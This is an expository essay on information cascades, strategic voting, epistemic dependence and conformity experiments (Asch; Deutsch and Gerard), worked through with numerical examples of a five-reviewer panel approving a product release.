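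In each case the later reviewers examined the release and set aside what they found, but they may eventually stop looking. A reviewer has no reason to spend a week examining a release if she knows that nothing she is likely to find could change her verdict. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when private evidence takes even a little money or effort to obtain, people eventually stop obtaining it. On a real panel, a cascade would therefore probably show up as brief reviews rather than as faults that reviewers found and disregarded.

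A veto rule also means that only approvals can cascade, because one refusal ends the process. The 1992 paper gives an example of the reverse, in which a manuscript goes from journal to journal until one accepts it. A referee who hears of earlier rejections leans towards another, and only rejections can cascade because one acceptance ends the process.

### Who goes first

A small difference in expertise can start a cascade at once. Suppose Ann reviews first and her findings are right 71 per cent of the time, while everyone else's are right 70 per cent of the time. If Ann approves and Bob's own finding is unfavourable, he still follows her because her finding is slightly more reliable, and so does everyone after him. The panel is then right 71 per cent of the time, whereas a long line of reviewers who were all 70 per cent accurate would have reached 75 per cent. Bikhchandani and colleagues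 call someone in Ann's position a fashion leader.

A shared document can have the same effect. If all the reviewers first read a test report that is right 71 per cent of the time, and their own findings are slightly less reliable, no reviewer's finding can outweigh the report and they will all follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic may run this risk because their approvers rely mainly on colleagues' documents. Sharing good evidence is still worthwhile, since a panel that follows a report that is right 95 per cent of the time will be right just as often. A shared report does harm when it is only slightly better than what each reviewer could have found alone.

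An old remedy is to let the most senior people speak last. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin voted from most junior to most senior, and some modern courts, including those of the United States Navy, do something similar. This order stops the best-informed person from deciding the outcome with the first vote. But Bikhchandani and colleagues find that cascades still tend to form quickly unless each later judge knows more than all the earlier ones combined.

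### Cascades and herds

In a cascade, a reviewer's finding makes no difference to her verdict. In a herd, everyone from some point on gives the same verdict, although stronger evidence might have led some of them to a different one. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that whether people herd without being in a cascade depends on how strong a private finding can be. If its strength has a limit, the earlier verdicts can outweigh anything a reviewer might find, and the group may settle on the wrong verdict for good. If there is no limit, a reviewer may always find evidence strong enough to justify disagreeing, and the group eventually settles on the correct verdict.

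Suppose that a reviewer who examines a flawed release has a 20 per cent chance of finding proof of the flaw (such as a crash she can reproduce), a 50 per cent chance of finding only something suspicious, and a 30 per cent chance of finding nothing. When the release is sound, she finds something suspicious 10 per cent of the time and never finds proof. These figures keep the error rates of the five-reviewer example. The second reviewer and those after her will sign despite a suspicion, but not despite proof. The first approval has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each later approval has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Five approvals in sequence therefore have a ratio of 3 × 1.25⁴, or about 7.3, and twenty have a ratio of about 208.

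A long list of signatures can therefore mean a good deal, provided that each signer actually reviewed the release and would have reported a decisive fault. It mainly rules out flaws that a single reviewer could have proved. Reviewers who follow one another can still sign off without noticing that their separate doubts, which none of them could prove, would have been worrying if pooled.

In an intermediate case, findings may have limited strength but vary so finely that a reviewer with the strongest possible contrary finding always dissents. Each further approval then conveys a little information, but the amounts shrink so fast that their total never settles the question. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that data could not show whether very strong findings are extremely rare or impossible. The difference hardly matters for a panel of ordinary size, because if colleagues would have to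 wait years to see a reviewer dissent, that reviewer's approval this month adds almost no information.

### Why a little new evidence can overturn many approvals

Reviewers who understand that they are in a cascade know that it rests on weak evidence. In the example with 70 per cent accuracy, a thousand approvals have a ratio of 3.05. If the organisation then publishes an unfavourable result from a test that is right only 57 per cent of the time, the next reviewer's own finding counts again, and she refuses if it is also unfavourable. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that public evidence weaker than one person's private finding can break a cascade of any length.

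Agreement is harder to overturn when people enforce it. If a panel is unanimous because dissenters suffer for it, each new signature makes the next dissent harder, and a weak test result will change nothing. How reviewers respond to bad news is therefore a clue to why they agreed. A panel that reconsiders after modest contrary evidence may have been in a cascade, while one that does not either has strong evidence or is under some other pressure.

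Occasional news of this kind also makes lasting mistakes much less likely. In the 1992 paper's model, if findings are right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person has an 81 per cent chance of being in the correct cascade without any public evidence. The chance rises to 86 per cent if one extra finding, on average, becomes public along the way, and to 98 per cent with ten. The paper cites 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village as a possible real case of a reversal. None of them used a new hybrid seed in 1945 and 60 per cent did by 1947, but only 3 per cent did in 1949 because they had decided that the corn tasted worse. The growers had eaten the corn by then, so the case is better evidence that new information can reverse a choice than that they had been copying each other.

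People who ignore their predecessors also supply new evidence. Peres and colleagues studied a sequence in which some people, called revealers, follow only their own finding, though nobody knows who they are. Each revealer risks a mistake but gives everyone later something to learn from. In the best long-run policy, the person in position t is a revealer with probability proportional to 1 ÷ t. For findings that are right 70 per cent of the time, their formula gives about 24 ÷ t, so the first 23 people would rely on their own findings. The result is about very long sequences and does not prove what is best for five reviewers, but it gives no support to a panel in which the third reviewer already defers to the first two.

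### Verdicts, scores and reasons

Cascades form because a yes or no hides most of what a reviewer knows. If each reviewer could see the earlier findings as well as the verdicts, evidence would keep accumulating, and a long enough sequence of reviewers would almost certainly reach the right verdict. The verdicts would at first be the same as in a cascade. They would differ only if later findings went against an early run of approvals, because reviewers who could see those findings would eventually start rejecting the release.

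Approvals are more informative when reviewers share their findings as well as their verdicts, even to an outsider who sees only the signatures. If each reviewer is 70 per cent accurate, five approvals in a row have a likelihood ratio of about 8 when findings are shared and 3.05 when only verdicts are. An outsider who could also read the findings, and saw that all five were favourable, would have a ratio of 69. The written reasons for a sign-off can therefore be much more informative than the sign-off itself.

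A finer scale of verdicts also helps, though not always. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who choose a number between 0 and 1 and whose loss is the square of its distance from the truth. Suppose reviewers can approve (1), refuse (0) or give a verdict halfway between (0.5), and each reviewer's finding is right 70 per cent of the time. After a favourable finding, approving has an expected loss of 0.3, while the middle verdict has a certain loss of 0.25. Refusing after an unfavourable finding also has an expected loss of 0.3. The first reviewer therefore chooses the middle verdict whatever she has found, so later reviewers learn nothing from it and choose the same. An option such as "approve with reservations" could have this effect if reviewers find it the safest one.

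With five evenly spaced scores, the first reviewer says 0.75 after a favourable finding and 0.25 after an unfavourable one, so the next reviewer can tell which finding it was. A cascade then begins only when favourable findings outnumber unfavourable ones by four, or the reverse, and the ratio is then about 30. If reviewers could state an exact probability, their colleagues could work out every finding. All of this assumes that reviewers report honestly and use the scale the same way.

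### Counting copies as separate evidence

Everyone in these models knows who is copying whom and discounts the copied approvals, but real people may not. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin, in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010), asked what happens if each person believes that every predecessor acted only on private evidence. A reviewer who makes this mistake after nine approvals multiplies nine ratios of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 and gets a likelihood ratio of about 2,000, when the correct figure is 3.05. Modest contrary evidence would no longer change her mind, so the cascade is no longer fragile.

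The error does harm even when reviewers state exactly how confident they are. Let each favourable finding count as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, with every reviewer announcing the sum of the earlier announcements and her own finding. (Adding these units amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios.) The second reviewer's announcement contains the first reviewer's finding. The third adds both announcements and so counts that finding twice. The fifth reviewer announces

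8 × first + 4 × second + 2 × third + fourth + fifth

where each word stands for that reviewer's finding. The first finding alone has as much weight as the other four together. If the first two findings are favourable and the next three unfavourable, the evidence as a whole is slightly against the release, with odds of 7 to 3 that it is flawed. The fifth reviewer, whose own finding is unfavourable, nevertheless announces +8, which corresponds to odds of nearly 900 to 1 that it is sound.

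Eyster and Rabin showed that such people can become almost certain of something false, and that they may do worse on average than if they had seen nobody else's choice. Outsiders make the same mistake if they treat five signatures as five examinations. A reviewer also makes it by counting a safety report, a summary of the report and a memo citing the summary as three sources.

Reviewers who avoid this error still learn slowly if they see only each other's choices. In *Rational Groupthink* (2021), Matan Harel, Elchanan Mossel, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz model a group whose members keep receiving private evidence and repeatedly see each other's choices, much like a committee that reconsiders a product every month. The speed of learning is how fast the probability of a mistake falls in the long run. When the evidence is normally distributed, a group of any size that sees only choices learns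 more slowly than four people who share their evidence. Forty people who shared their evidence would learn ten times as fast as those four.

The cause is an early consensus. A member who begins to have doubts still sees everyone else agreeing, so she waits until her own evidence is strong enough to outweigh theirs. The others do the same, so for long periods they all make the same choice and none of them can tell how many have doubts. Unlike in Janis's account of groupthink, nobody in the model fears punishment or wants to fit in. The bound of four applies to long-run speed, so little can be inferred from it about a single meeting. But it does suggest that repeated unanimous votes by the same committee add less evidence than one would expect from the number of votes.

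### When a reviewer's vote matters under a veto rule

A secret, simultaneous ballot prevents reviewers from copying each other, but they can still reason about each other. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) examines this in juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict, in which case they presumably have evidence of guilt. A juror who privately leans towards acquittal may therefore reason that, if her vote matters, the defendant is probably guilty. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen describes this as a juror with limited information delegating the decision to the group.

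If a reviewer on the panel of five finds a fault, her refusal to sign matters only if the other four approve. If she assumes that they sign sincerely, meaning that each follows their own finding, then their four approvals and her fault are the same evidence as the four-to-one vote discussed earlier. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 11.6 and gives odds of about 46 to 1 that the release is sound. If she thinks 10 to 1 is good enough, she should sign despite the fault she found. She would reach the same conclusion if she were the last to sign in a sequence of sincere reviewers, because she would see the same four approvals.

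However, the other four can reason in the same way. If everyone signed regardless of what they found, the signatures would carry no information, and she should go back to relying on the fault she found. In equilibrium, a reviewer who finds a fault therefore signs only some of the time. If the required odds are 10 to 1, she signs with a probability of about 0.22. When the others do the same, their approvals are just weak enough that she is indifferent between signing and refusing.

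| | Sound releases that pass | Flawed releases that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must sign, and all sign sincerely | 59% | 0.24% | 243 |
| All five must sign, and all reason strategically | 66% | 1.9% | 36 |
| Four of five must sign, and all sign sincerely | 92% | 3.1% | 30 |

When reviewers reason strategically, nearly eight times as many flawed releases pass, so an observer who assumed sincere signatures would have far too much confidence in them. Yet the change is an improvement by the reviewers' own standard. Their requirement of 10 to 1 implies that letting a flawed release through is ten times as bad as holding a sound one back. With errors weighted this way, losses per 1,000 reviews fall from 332 with sincere signing to 306 with strategic signing, because the sincere panel stops so many sound releases. A rule that tolerates one refusal does much better than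 unanimity, with losses of 127, and gives reviewers no reason to sign insincerely.

Adding strategic reviewers makes unanimous sign-off less informative. With twenty, 63 per cent of sound releases and 3.1 per cent of flawed ones pass, so a sound release is about 20 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. As the panel grows without limit, this ratio falls to 17.5, below the 27 of three independent assessments, and about 3.5 per cent of flawed releases still pass. With each extra signer, a doubter finds it more plausible that the others cannot all be wrong, and so signs more readily. If release required only two thirds of the signatures, the chances of blocking a sound release and of passing a flawed one would both shrink towards zero as the panel grew.

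### Discussion and delay

Reviewers usually talk before they sign, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model leaves this out. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either communication among the jurors or the possibility of a mistrial. Coughlan finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, meaning that no juror gains by departing from it. Under those conditions, requiring unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule.

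Coughlan modelled discussion as a straw poll, a non-binding vote whose result everyone sees before the real one. If all the reviewers require the same strength of evidence, none has a reason to mislead the others. Suppose the panel of five each require odds of 10 to 1 that a release is sound. They would all sign if at most one had found a fault, since the odds would be at least 46 to 1. If two had found a fault, the odds would be 2.2 to 1 and they would all refuse. As under the four-of-five rule, 92 per cent of sound releases and 3.1 per cent of flawed ones would pass.

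Honest discussion therefore gives the panel its best decisions but reduces the likelihood ratio of its unanimity from 243 to about 30. Five signatures now mean that four or five examinations went well, rather than all five. An outsider needs the straw poll to tell whether it was four or five.

A mistrial matters because it makes a refusal less final. The equivalent for a release is a refusal that leads to more tests instead of cancellation. Approval is more informative when a launch is easier to postpone. In the example, a reviewer who finds a fault still signs because the odds are 46 to 1 and she requires only 10 to 1. If refusing would only delay the release by two weeks, she may reasonably require 100 to 1 and so refuse. Since the other reviewers would do the same, every signature is sincere, and five signatures again have a ratio of 243.

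Discussion works less well when reviewers have different standards. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, model a jury of three. Strict jurors will convict only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, and lenient ones will convict if at least one does. Similarly, a cautious reviewer would need three favourable findings to approve a release, while an eager reviewer would need only one.

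Suppose the eager reviewer has found a fault and the release needs all three signatures. Her statement in the discussion affects the outcome only if it persuades a cautious colleague to sign, which requires both other reviewers to have favourable findings. She would then want the release to go ahead, so she gains by hiding the fault. If their findings turn out to be bad, she can still refuse to sign, so the lie does her no harm. Keeping everyone's standards private does not remove this incentive. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that a unanimity rule permits full sharing of evidence only if everyone knows that the members would always agree after seeing all of it.

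Under majority rule, the eager reviewer's false claim of a favourable finding might lead two eager colleagues to approve a release when all three findings were bad. She could not then stop them. This risk may keep her honest if she does not know her colleagues' standards. The paper's formula implies that, when findings are right 70 per cent of the time, she tells the truth as long as each colleague has at most about a 57 per cent chance of being cautious. This limit rises to 74 per cent when findings are right 90 per cent of the time.

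The argument assumes that reviewers can say anything without penalty and that no one can check what they say. But someone who hides a reproducible crash risks discovery when a colleague runs the same test or when the product fails in use. The incentive to conceal is therefore probably strongest for matters of judgment, such as how much a borderline test result should worry the panel. Organisations also choose reviewers partly because their standards differ, with engineers who want to launch and safety staff who want to wait. Under a veto rule, this mixture makes it difficult for reviewers to share information.

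### Strategic voting in the laboratory

Feddersen himself told Kellogg Insight that the jury model was "not a claim about how people actually reason" and that it did not justify abolishing unanimous verdicts. Few reviewers will have calculated the odds that apply when their vote is decisive, but many will have reasoned informally that if everyone else is happy with a release, they themselves have probably misunderstood something.

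Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They put people in groups of three or six and gave each person a private clue. The groups then chose between the equivalents of conviction and acquittal, by majority or by unanimity, with or without discussing it first. If clues are right 70 per cent of the time and jurors convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reasoning implies that a member whose clue points to innocence should vote to convict 31 per cent of the time in a group of three and 65 per cent in a group of six.

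Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of the participants voted to convict against their own clue, roughly as the theory predicts. But unanimity produced fewer wrong convictions than majority rule, whereas Feddersen and Pesendorfer had expected more. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey could account for both results, in the groups that had no discussion, with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one vote to acquit blocks a conviction, whether it is a mistake or comes from a member who sticks to her clue. Requiring unanimous sign-off may therefore prevent bad releases better than the theory predicts, even though some of the people who sign have found a fault and not reported it.

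## Whether a belief taken over from a colleague adds evidence

If a reviewer signs because a colleague has signed, her belief is inherited. Philosophers disagree about whether her agreement gives an outsider any further reason to trust the release. Everyday examples support both views. A rumour doesn't become more credible when ten people repeat it after hearing it from the same person, but most patients would trust a surgeon more after learning that other doctors go to her for their own operations.

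### Goldman's test

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could choose between experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to side with the larger group. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but anyone who has already considered the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs.

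Goldman proved the point with likelihood ratios. If X and Y both approve a release, the ratio for the two approvals is the ratio for X's approval multiplied by

P(Y approves, if X approves and the release is sound) ÷ P(Y approves, if X approves and the release is flawed)

This factor measures how much evidence Y's approval adds. A blind follower approves whenever X does, so both probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and her approval adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, as long as she is equally likely to follow him whether he is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

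Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. This requirement is weaker than full conditional independence. Y can meet it by reaching her verdict without relying on X at all, as a second eyewitness would, or by listening to X's reasons, thinking of objections that X missed, and agreeing only after answering them.

### Three ways to second a verdict

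Suppose Ines, who is as accurate as each reviewer on the panel of five, has examined a release and approved it, so the odds that it is sound are 12 to 1. She wrongly approves 30 of every 100 flawed releases. In 10 of these, the test results reveal the fault, but she reasons badly about them. In 15, the fault happens not to appear during the test. In the other 5, her test cannot detect that kind of fault.

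Frank forwards Ines's verdict without reading her report. Clara reads the report and checks the reasoning. At best, Clara catches all 10 cases of bad reasoning and never objects to a sound release, but she cannot detect a fault that doesn't show up in the results. Tess repeats the test and judges the new results herself. She is as good a reviewer as Ines, and her mistakes are independent of Ines's, except that her test has the same blind spot. Of the 30 flawed releases that Ines approves, Tess therefore approves all 5 in the blind spot and about a quarter of the other 25.

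| Second reviewer | Chance of signing if Ines approved a sound release | Chance of signing if Ines approved a flawed release | Factor added | Odds after both approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, who forwards the verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Clara, who checks the reasoning | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 18 to 1 |
| Tess, who repeats the test | 0.9 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 28 to 1 |
| A conditionally independent reviewer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 36 to 1 |

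If Ines, Frank, Clara and Tess all sign, their four approvals have a ratio of about 9, the same as two conditionally independent ones.

Repeating a test can add less evidence than reading about it. If half of Ines's mistakes came from bad reasoning and half from the blind spot, Clara would add a factor of 2 and Tess only about 1.5.

### Vouching for the source

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman has shown why. He objects to what he calls the non-independence principle, that someone who knows two opinions are wholly dependent should count only one of them. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate, Coady's objection is that Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, when they measure how far it is rational to believe something on given evidence. An outsider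 gains evidence by learning that someone else relies on a particular expert. For example, people who always repeat one meteorologist's forecast may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at forecasting the weather themselves.

To fit this into the release example, suppose an outsider does not know whether Ines is careful and approves 10 per cent of flawed releases, or careless and approves 50 per cent. If the two are equally likely, the average is 30 per cent, as before. But Frank knows her work. Without looking at the release, he seconds a careful colleague's approval 90 per cent of the time and a careless colleague's 30 per cent of the time. Since approvals of flawed releases come mostly from careless reviewers, the outsider should expect him to second 60 per cent of Ines's approvals of sound releases and 40 per cent of her approvals of flawed ones. His signature now adds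 a factor of 1.5, as much as Clara's.

Coady is right that someone who has examined nothing can add evidence. But Frank in this example also passes Goldman's test, because he is more likely to agree with Ines when she is right, so the example is consistent with Goldman's formula. However many colleagues vouch for Ines, they can establish only that she is careful, and a careful reviewer's approval has a ratio of 9. They add nothing if they would have signed no matter who wrote the report, as may happen on a panel whose managers choose the lead reviewer.

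### Monitoring and the chance of dissent

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 for a broader conclusion. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument with an exam in which Chad takes his answer from Beth. The argument concerns epistemic peers, people with equal evidence and equal ability to judge it, and it runs as follows:

1. Chad relies on Beth either autonomously or blindly. If he is autonomous, he judges how reliable she is, watches for signs of error and compares her answer with what he already believes.
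2. If he is autonomous, his agreement adds support, because he has either checked the answer or vouched for Beth.
3. If he is blind, his agreement adds nothing. But he would have copied any nonsense, so he is not Beth's peer.
4. Among peers, therefore, a dependent belief can add support, and the principle that it never does is false.

Barnett replies to the third step with a case in which peers are completely dependent but still rational. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, and millions of other people judge it by the way the bird struts. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. The millions together provide no more evidence than one of them would alone, although they are all rational and none has copied anyone. By the same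 reasoning, five laboratories that carry out the same procedure perfectly on the same material provide no more evidence than one.

Barnett concludes that dependence between opinions is determined by what an observer could have predicted. One opinion depends completely on another if the observer could have been certain, before learning either opinion, that the two would match. Copying is the most familiar way for this to happen, but there are others.

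On this account, Lackey is right about monitoring only when the monitoring would sometimes have led to dissent. If Chad double-checks Beth's answers but never changes one, his checking adds no evidence. If he instead finds half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, his agreement does add some. When Beth is right five times in six, it raises an observer's confidence in her answer from 83 per cent to about 91 per cent. If they had worked independently with equal skill, it would have raised it to 96 per cent.

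Barnett also distinguishes vouching for someone from agreeing with them. If an observer already knows that Chad trusts Beth, the answer he copied from her adds no evidence, since his opinion of her would be just as useful if he had missed the exam. Similarly, if Frank tells the outsider that Ines is trustworthy, the ratio for her approval rises from 3 to 4.5 whether or not he then signs.

However, Chad's answer can add no evidence even when it isn't certain to match Beth's. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die and copies Beth unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Anyone who knows Beth's answer learns nothing from his. Goldman's factor covers this case directly, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

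### Independent convergence and partial dependence

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in a passage that Alves and Posselt quote, argues that a few people who reach a belief independently can be better evidence for it than millions who do not. He says that higher birth rates in Muslim countries would not have strengthened the intellectual case for Islam. The release example supports his point, because one independent approval adds more evidence to Ines's approval than a million blind followers would. But Kelly's contrast leaves out reviewers like Clara and Tess, who depend partly on Ines.

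In practice, most reviewers share some training and sources, but each has some experience that the others lack. A reviewer may also test one part of a product herself and take a colleague's word for the rest.

How much one reviewer depends on another can vary from one release to the next. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth when she is 90 per cent sure and works out the answer himself when she is less sure. A reviewer who does this adds no evidence when the lead reviewer is most confident, and so won't catch the lead reviewer's mistakes in those cases.

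Agreement can also be more valuable when judgments are partly dependent than when they are independent. If two people are each right five times in six but never make the same mistake, their agreement guarantees the right answer. Barnett admits that this extreme is unrealistic, but people with complementary skills come closer to it. The effect may be small. If Tess used a different test with an equally large blind spot for other faults, her approval would add a factor of 3.05 instead of 3.

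### When agreement indicates knowledge

Boaz Miller, another philosopher, objects that Goldman's test undervalues discussion and the division of labour. People who criticise each other's arguments, or share out a hard problem, often reach better conclusions than they would alone, even though their beliefs depend on one another. That is a good reason to trust the group's conclusion, but not to count each member's agreement as separate evidence.

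In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller asks what best explains the agreement as a whole. He argues that shared knowledge is the most likely explanation when three conditions hold, each of which is a matter of degree.

- **Social calibration.** The people who agree use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their basic terms. Miller cites an analysis of the United Nations population conference in Cairo in 1994, which attributes part of its consensus to phrases such as "reproductive rights" that countries could interpret in different ways.
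- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way, and nobody has ignored or suppressed evidence against the conclusion.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree have different backgrounds and interests. Miller imagines many kinds of study all finding that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. The agreement looks impressive until we learn that tobacco companies helped to pay for every study.

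The conditions are meant to exclude explanations for agreement such as a shared bias or a wish to present a united front. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a consensus report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. A reviewer might sign off on a release for similar reasons, to protect her department's standing or to spare customers a public dispute.

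People with different motives can also agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most medical researchers wrongly believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Several separate factors favoured this belief. An influential paper had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies profited from patients who had to keep taking antacids.

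An outsider can check some of these conditions for a release. If the organisation publishes its approval criteria, the outsider can see whether "acceptable risk" has a definite meaning that all the reviewers had to apply. Consilience is harder to check because it requires access to the test reports, and even a reader with access may not notice a result that the organisation left out. Diversity is the easiest to check if the reviewers' names and jobs are public, but an internal panel can only partly meet this condition. An engineer, a lawyer and a doctor may think differently, but they all have the same employer, much as the imagined smoking studies all had the same sponsor.

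### What a reviewer may believe and what her signature shows

A reviewer deciding whether she can rely on her colleagues faces a different question from an observer deciding what the reviewers' signatures show. The answers can conflict even when everyone reasons well.

Suppose Ines reviews a release with four colleagues who know less about it. Working alone, each colleague would approve 80 per cent of sound releases and 50 per cent of flawed ones. If four releases in five are sound, each colleague would be right 74 per cent of the time and Ines 86 per cent. If the colleagues are willing to approve any release that is more likely sound than flawed, all four do best to copy Ines's decision, whatever their own findings. Five approvals then have a likelihood ratio of only 3, the same as Ines's approval alone. If all five decided on their own findings, the ratio would be about 20, and the odds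 that a unanimously approved release is sound would be 79 to 1 instead of 12 to 1.

If the four signed according to their own findings, their signatures would add information, but under a veto rule only about 37 per cent of sound releases would win all five signatures, compared with 90 per cent if everyone follows Ines. Deferring to her is therefore not in itself negligent, and the four would hold less accurate beliefs if they trusted their own findings over hers. They could, however, believe what Ines believes and still report separately what they found.

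When reviewers report only a verdict, the observer has to decide how much independence to assume. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may assume that experts are independent and go by how many agree. Goldman allows us to presume that scientists are partly independent, because we expect them to criticise each other's views. Neither suggestion helps much when everyone approving a release works from the same documents, because that is evidence of dependence. Until the observer learns what each reviewer did, she has little reason to treat their approvals as much stronger evidence than a single examination.

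## Laboratory experiments on conformity and copying

Reviewers can sign off on a release despite having doubts, and an organisation rarely knows how often this happens because it cannot see what each reviewer found. In a laboratory, an experimenter can choose the evidence people see and compare it with what they report.

### One person against a unanimous group

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Small groups of male college students said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one in each group were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line, which differed from the right one by at least three quarters of an inch. The remaining student, who did not know this, answered last but one. The task was easy. Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without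 hearing anyone else's, got fewer than 1 per cent wrong.

The 123 students who faced a unanimous group answered wrongly 36.8 per cent of the time, but they differed greatly from one another.

| Wrong answers out of 12 | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 24% |
| 1 to 3 | 35 | 28% |
| 4 to 6 | 20 | 16% |
| 7 to 11 | 33 | 27% |
| All 12 | 6 | 5% |

Nearly two thirds of all the answers in the experiment were correct, although people often cite it as proof that most of us conform most of the time. About three quarters of the students gave at least one wrong answer, but fewer than a third (39 of 123) answered wrongly on more than half of the rounds. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* summarises a replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which 59 per cent of participants conformed at least once.

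Individual students were consistent. Those who made no mistakes in the first six of these rounds averaged 0.33 mistakes in the next six, while those who yielded every time in the first six averaged 5.7. Asch could not tell whether this came from their character or only from an early decision about how to handle the situation. If it came from character, an organisation could obtain unanimity by choosing reviewers who tend to yield.

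Asch interviewed the students afterwards and reported their reasons in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Others who yielded did not want to spoil the results, or took the disagreement as a sign of a personal defect that they had to hide. Some of those who held out came to believe that the group was right, but they felt obliged to report what they saw. A reviewer who did the same would still give an outsider her own evidence after her colleagues had convinced her that the release was sound.

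### The size of the majority and the effect of one ally

Asch also varied the number of opponents. Students answered wrongly 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two, 31.8 per cent against three and 35.1 per cent against four. Adding more had little effect, and with 15 opponents the rate was 31.2 per cent.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how informative the panel's five approvals are if the reviewers examine the release separately but announce their verdicts in turn. Suppose that the second reviewer, after finding a fault in a release the first has approved, still approves it 3.6 per cent of the time, and that the next three follow Asch's rates for two, three and four opponents. The fifth reviewer then approves a flawed release 55 per cent of the time if the first four have approved it, instead of 30. Five approvals have a likelihood ratio of about 59,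 compared with 243 for independent assessments. That is still strong evidence, but the estimate assumes that reviewers are as sure of the faults they find as Asch's students were of the lines.

Students made fewer errors when one other member of the group broke with the majority. If that person gave the right answer throughout, students erred only a quarter as often. Dissenters who were wrong also reduced errors. When the dissenter chose a line that was further from the truth than the majority's, the students' error rate fell to 9 per cent. When the dissenter's answer lay between the majority's and the truth, errors fell by only about a third.

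Students needed the ally's continued support. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. The students' errors immediately rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly to see the dean. A reviewer who raises an objection and later withdraws it may therefore leave a colleague who shares it as isolated as if no one had objected.

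Asch's students yielded most when everyone else gave the same answer, and reviewers who hear only approvals are in the same position. If one reviewer objects openly, a colleague who has found another fault will probably be more willing to mention it. Approvals in a split vote are therefore likely to match what the reviewers found more closely than approvals in a unanimous vote.

### Yielding for information and yielding for approval

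Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two reasons for following a group. Informational influence leads a person to take what others say as evidence about reality, while normative influence leads her to conform to what they expect of her. A reviewer who signs because her colleagues may have noticed something she missed is under informational influence. If she signs because she doesn't want to be the person who delays the launch, the influence is normative, and her belief may not have changed.

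To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with students at New York University and three people who gave wrong answers. In an anonymous version, the students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. Each student faced 24 unanimous wrong answers, half while the lines were in view and half after the experimenter had removed them.

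| Condition | Average wrong answers out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Face to face, after writing down and signing an answer | 2.5 |
| Anonymous, after writing down and signing an answer | 1.4 |

Anonymity alone reduced errors by only about a sixth. Deutsch and Gerard inferred that the students were partly treating the others' answers as evidence. However, many students had not realised that their answers were anonymous, so some of the remaining errors may have come from a wish to fit in.

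Privacy had a larger effect in a small test by Asch. Fourteen students heard the group answer aloud but wrote down their own answers, and they were wrong 12.5 per cent of the time, about a third of the usual rate. Their privacy was also incomplete, because all but one assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's.

Writing down an answer before hearing anyone else's reduced errors much more than anonymity did. Students who did so and signed the sheet made about two thirds fewer errors face to face and about three quarters fewer when anonymous. Even writing the answer on an erasable pad that nobody else would see reduced anonymous students' errors from 5.9 to 3.9. This suggests that verdicts reviewers write down before a meeting preserve independent assessments better than a secret ballot at the end.

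The prize doubled the number of errors, even though it rewarded accuracy. Every member of a winning group would receive theatre tickets, and anyone's mistake counted against the whole group. Seven of the 15 students in this condition said without prompting that they had felt an obligation to the others. Reviewers who share responsibility for a product may also feel obliged to agree out of loyalty, even though an accurate verdict would serve their common goal better.

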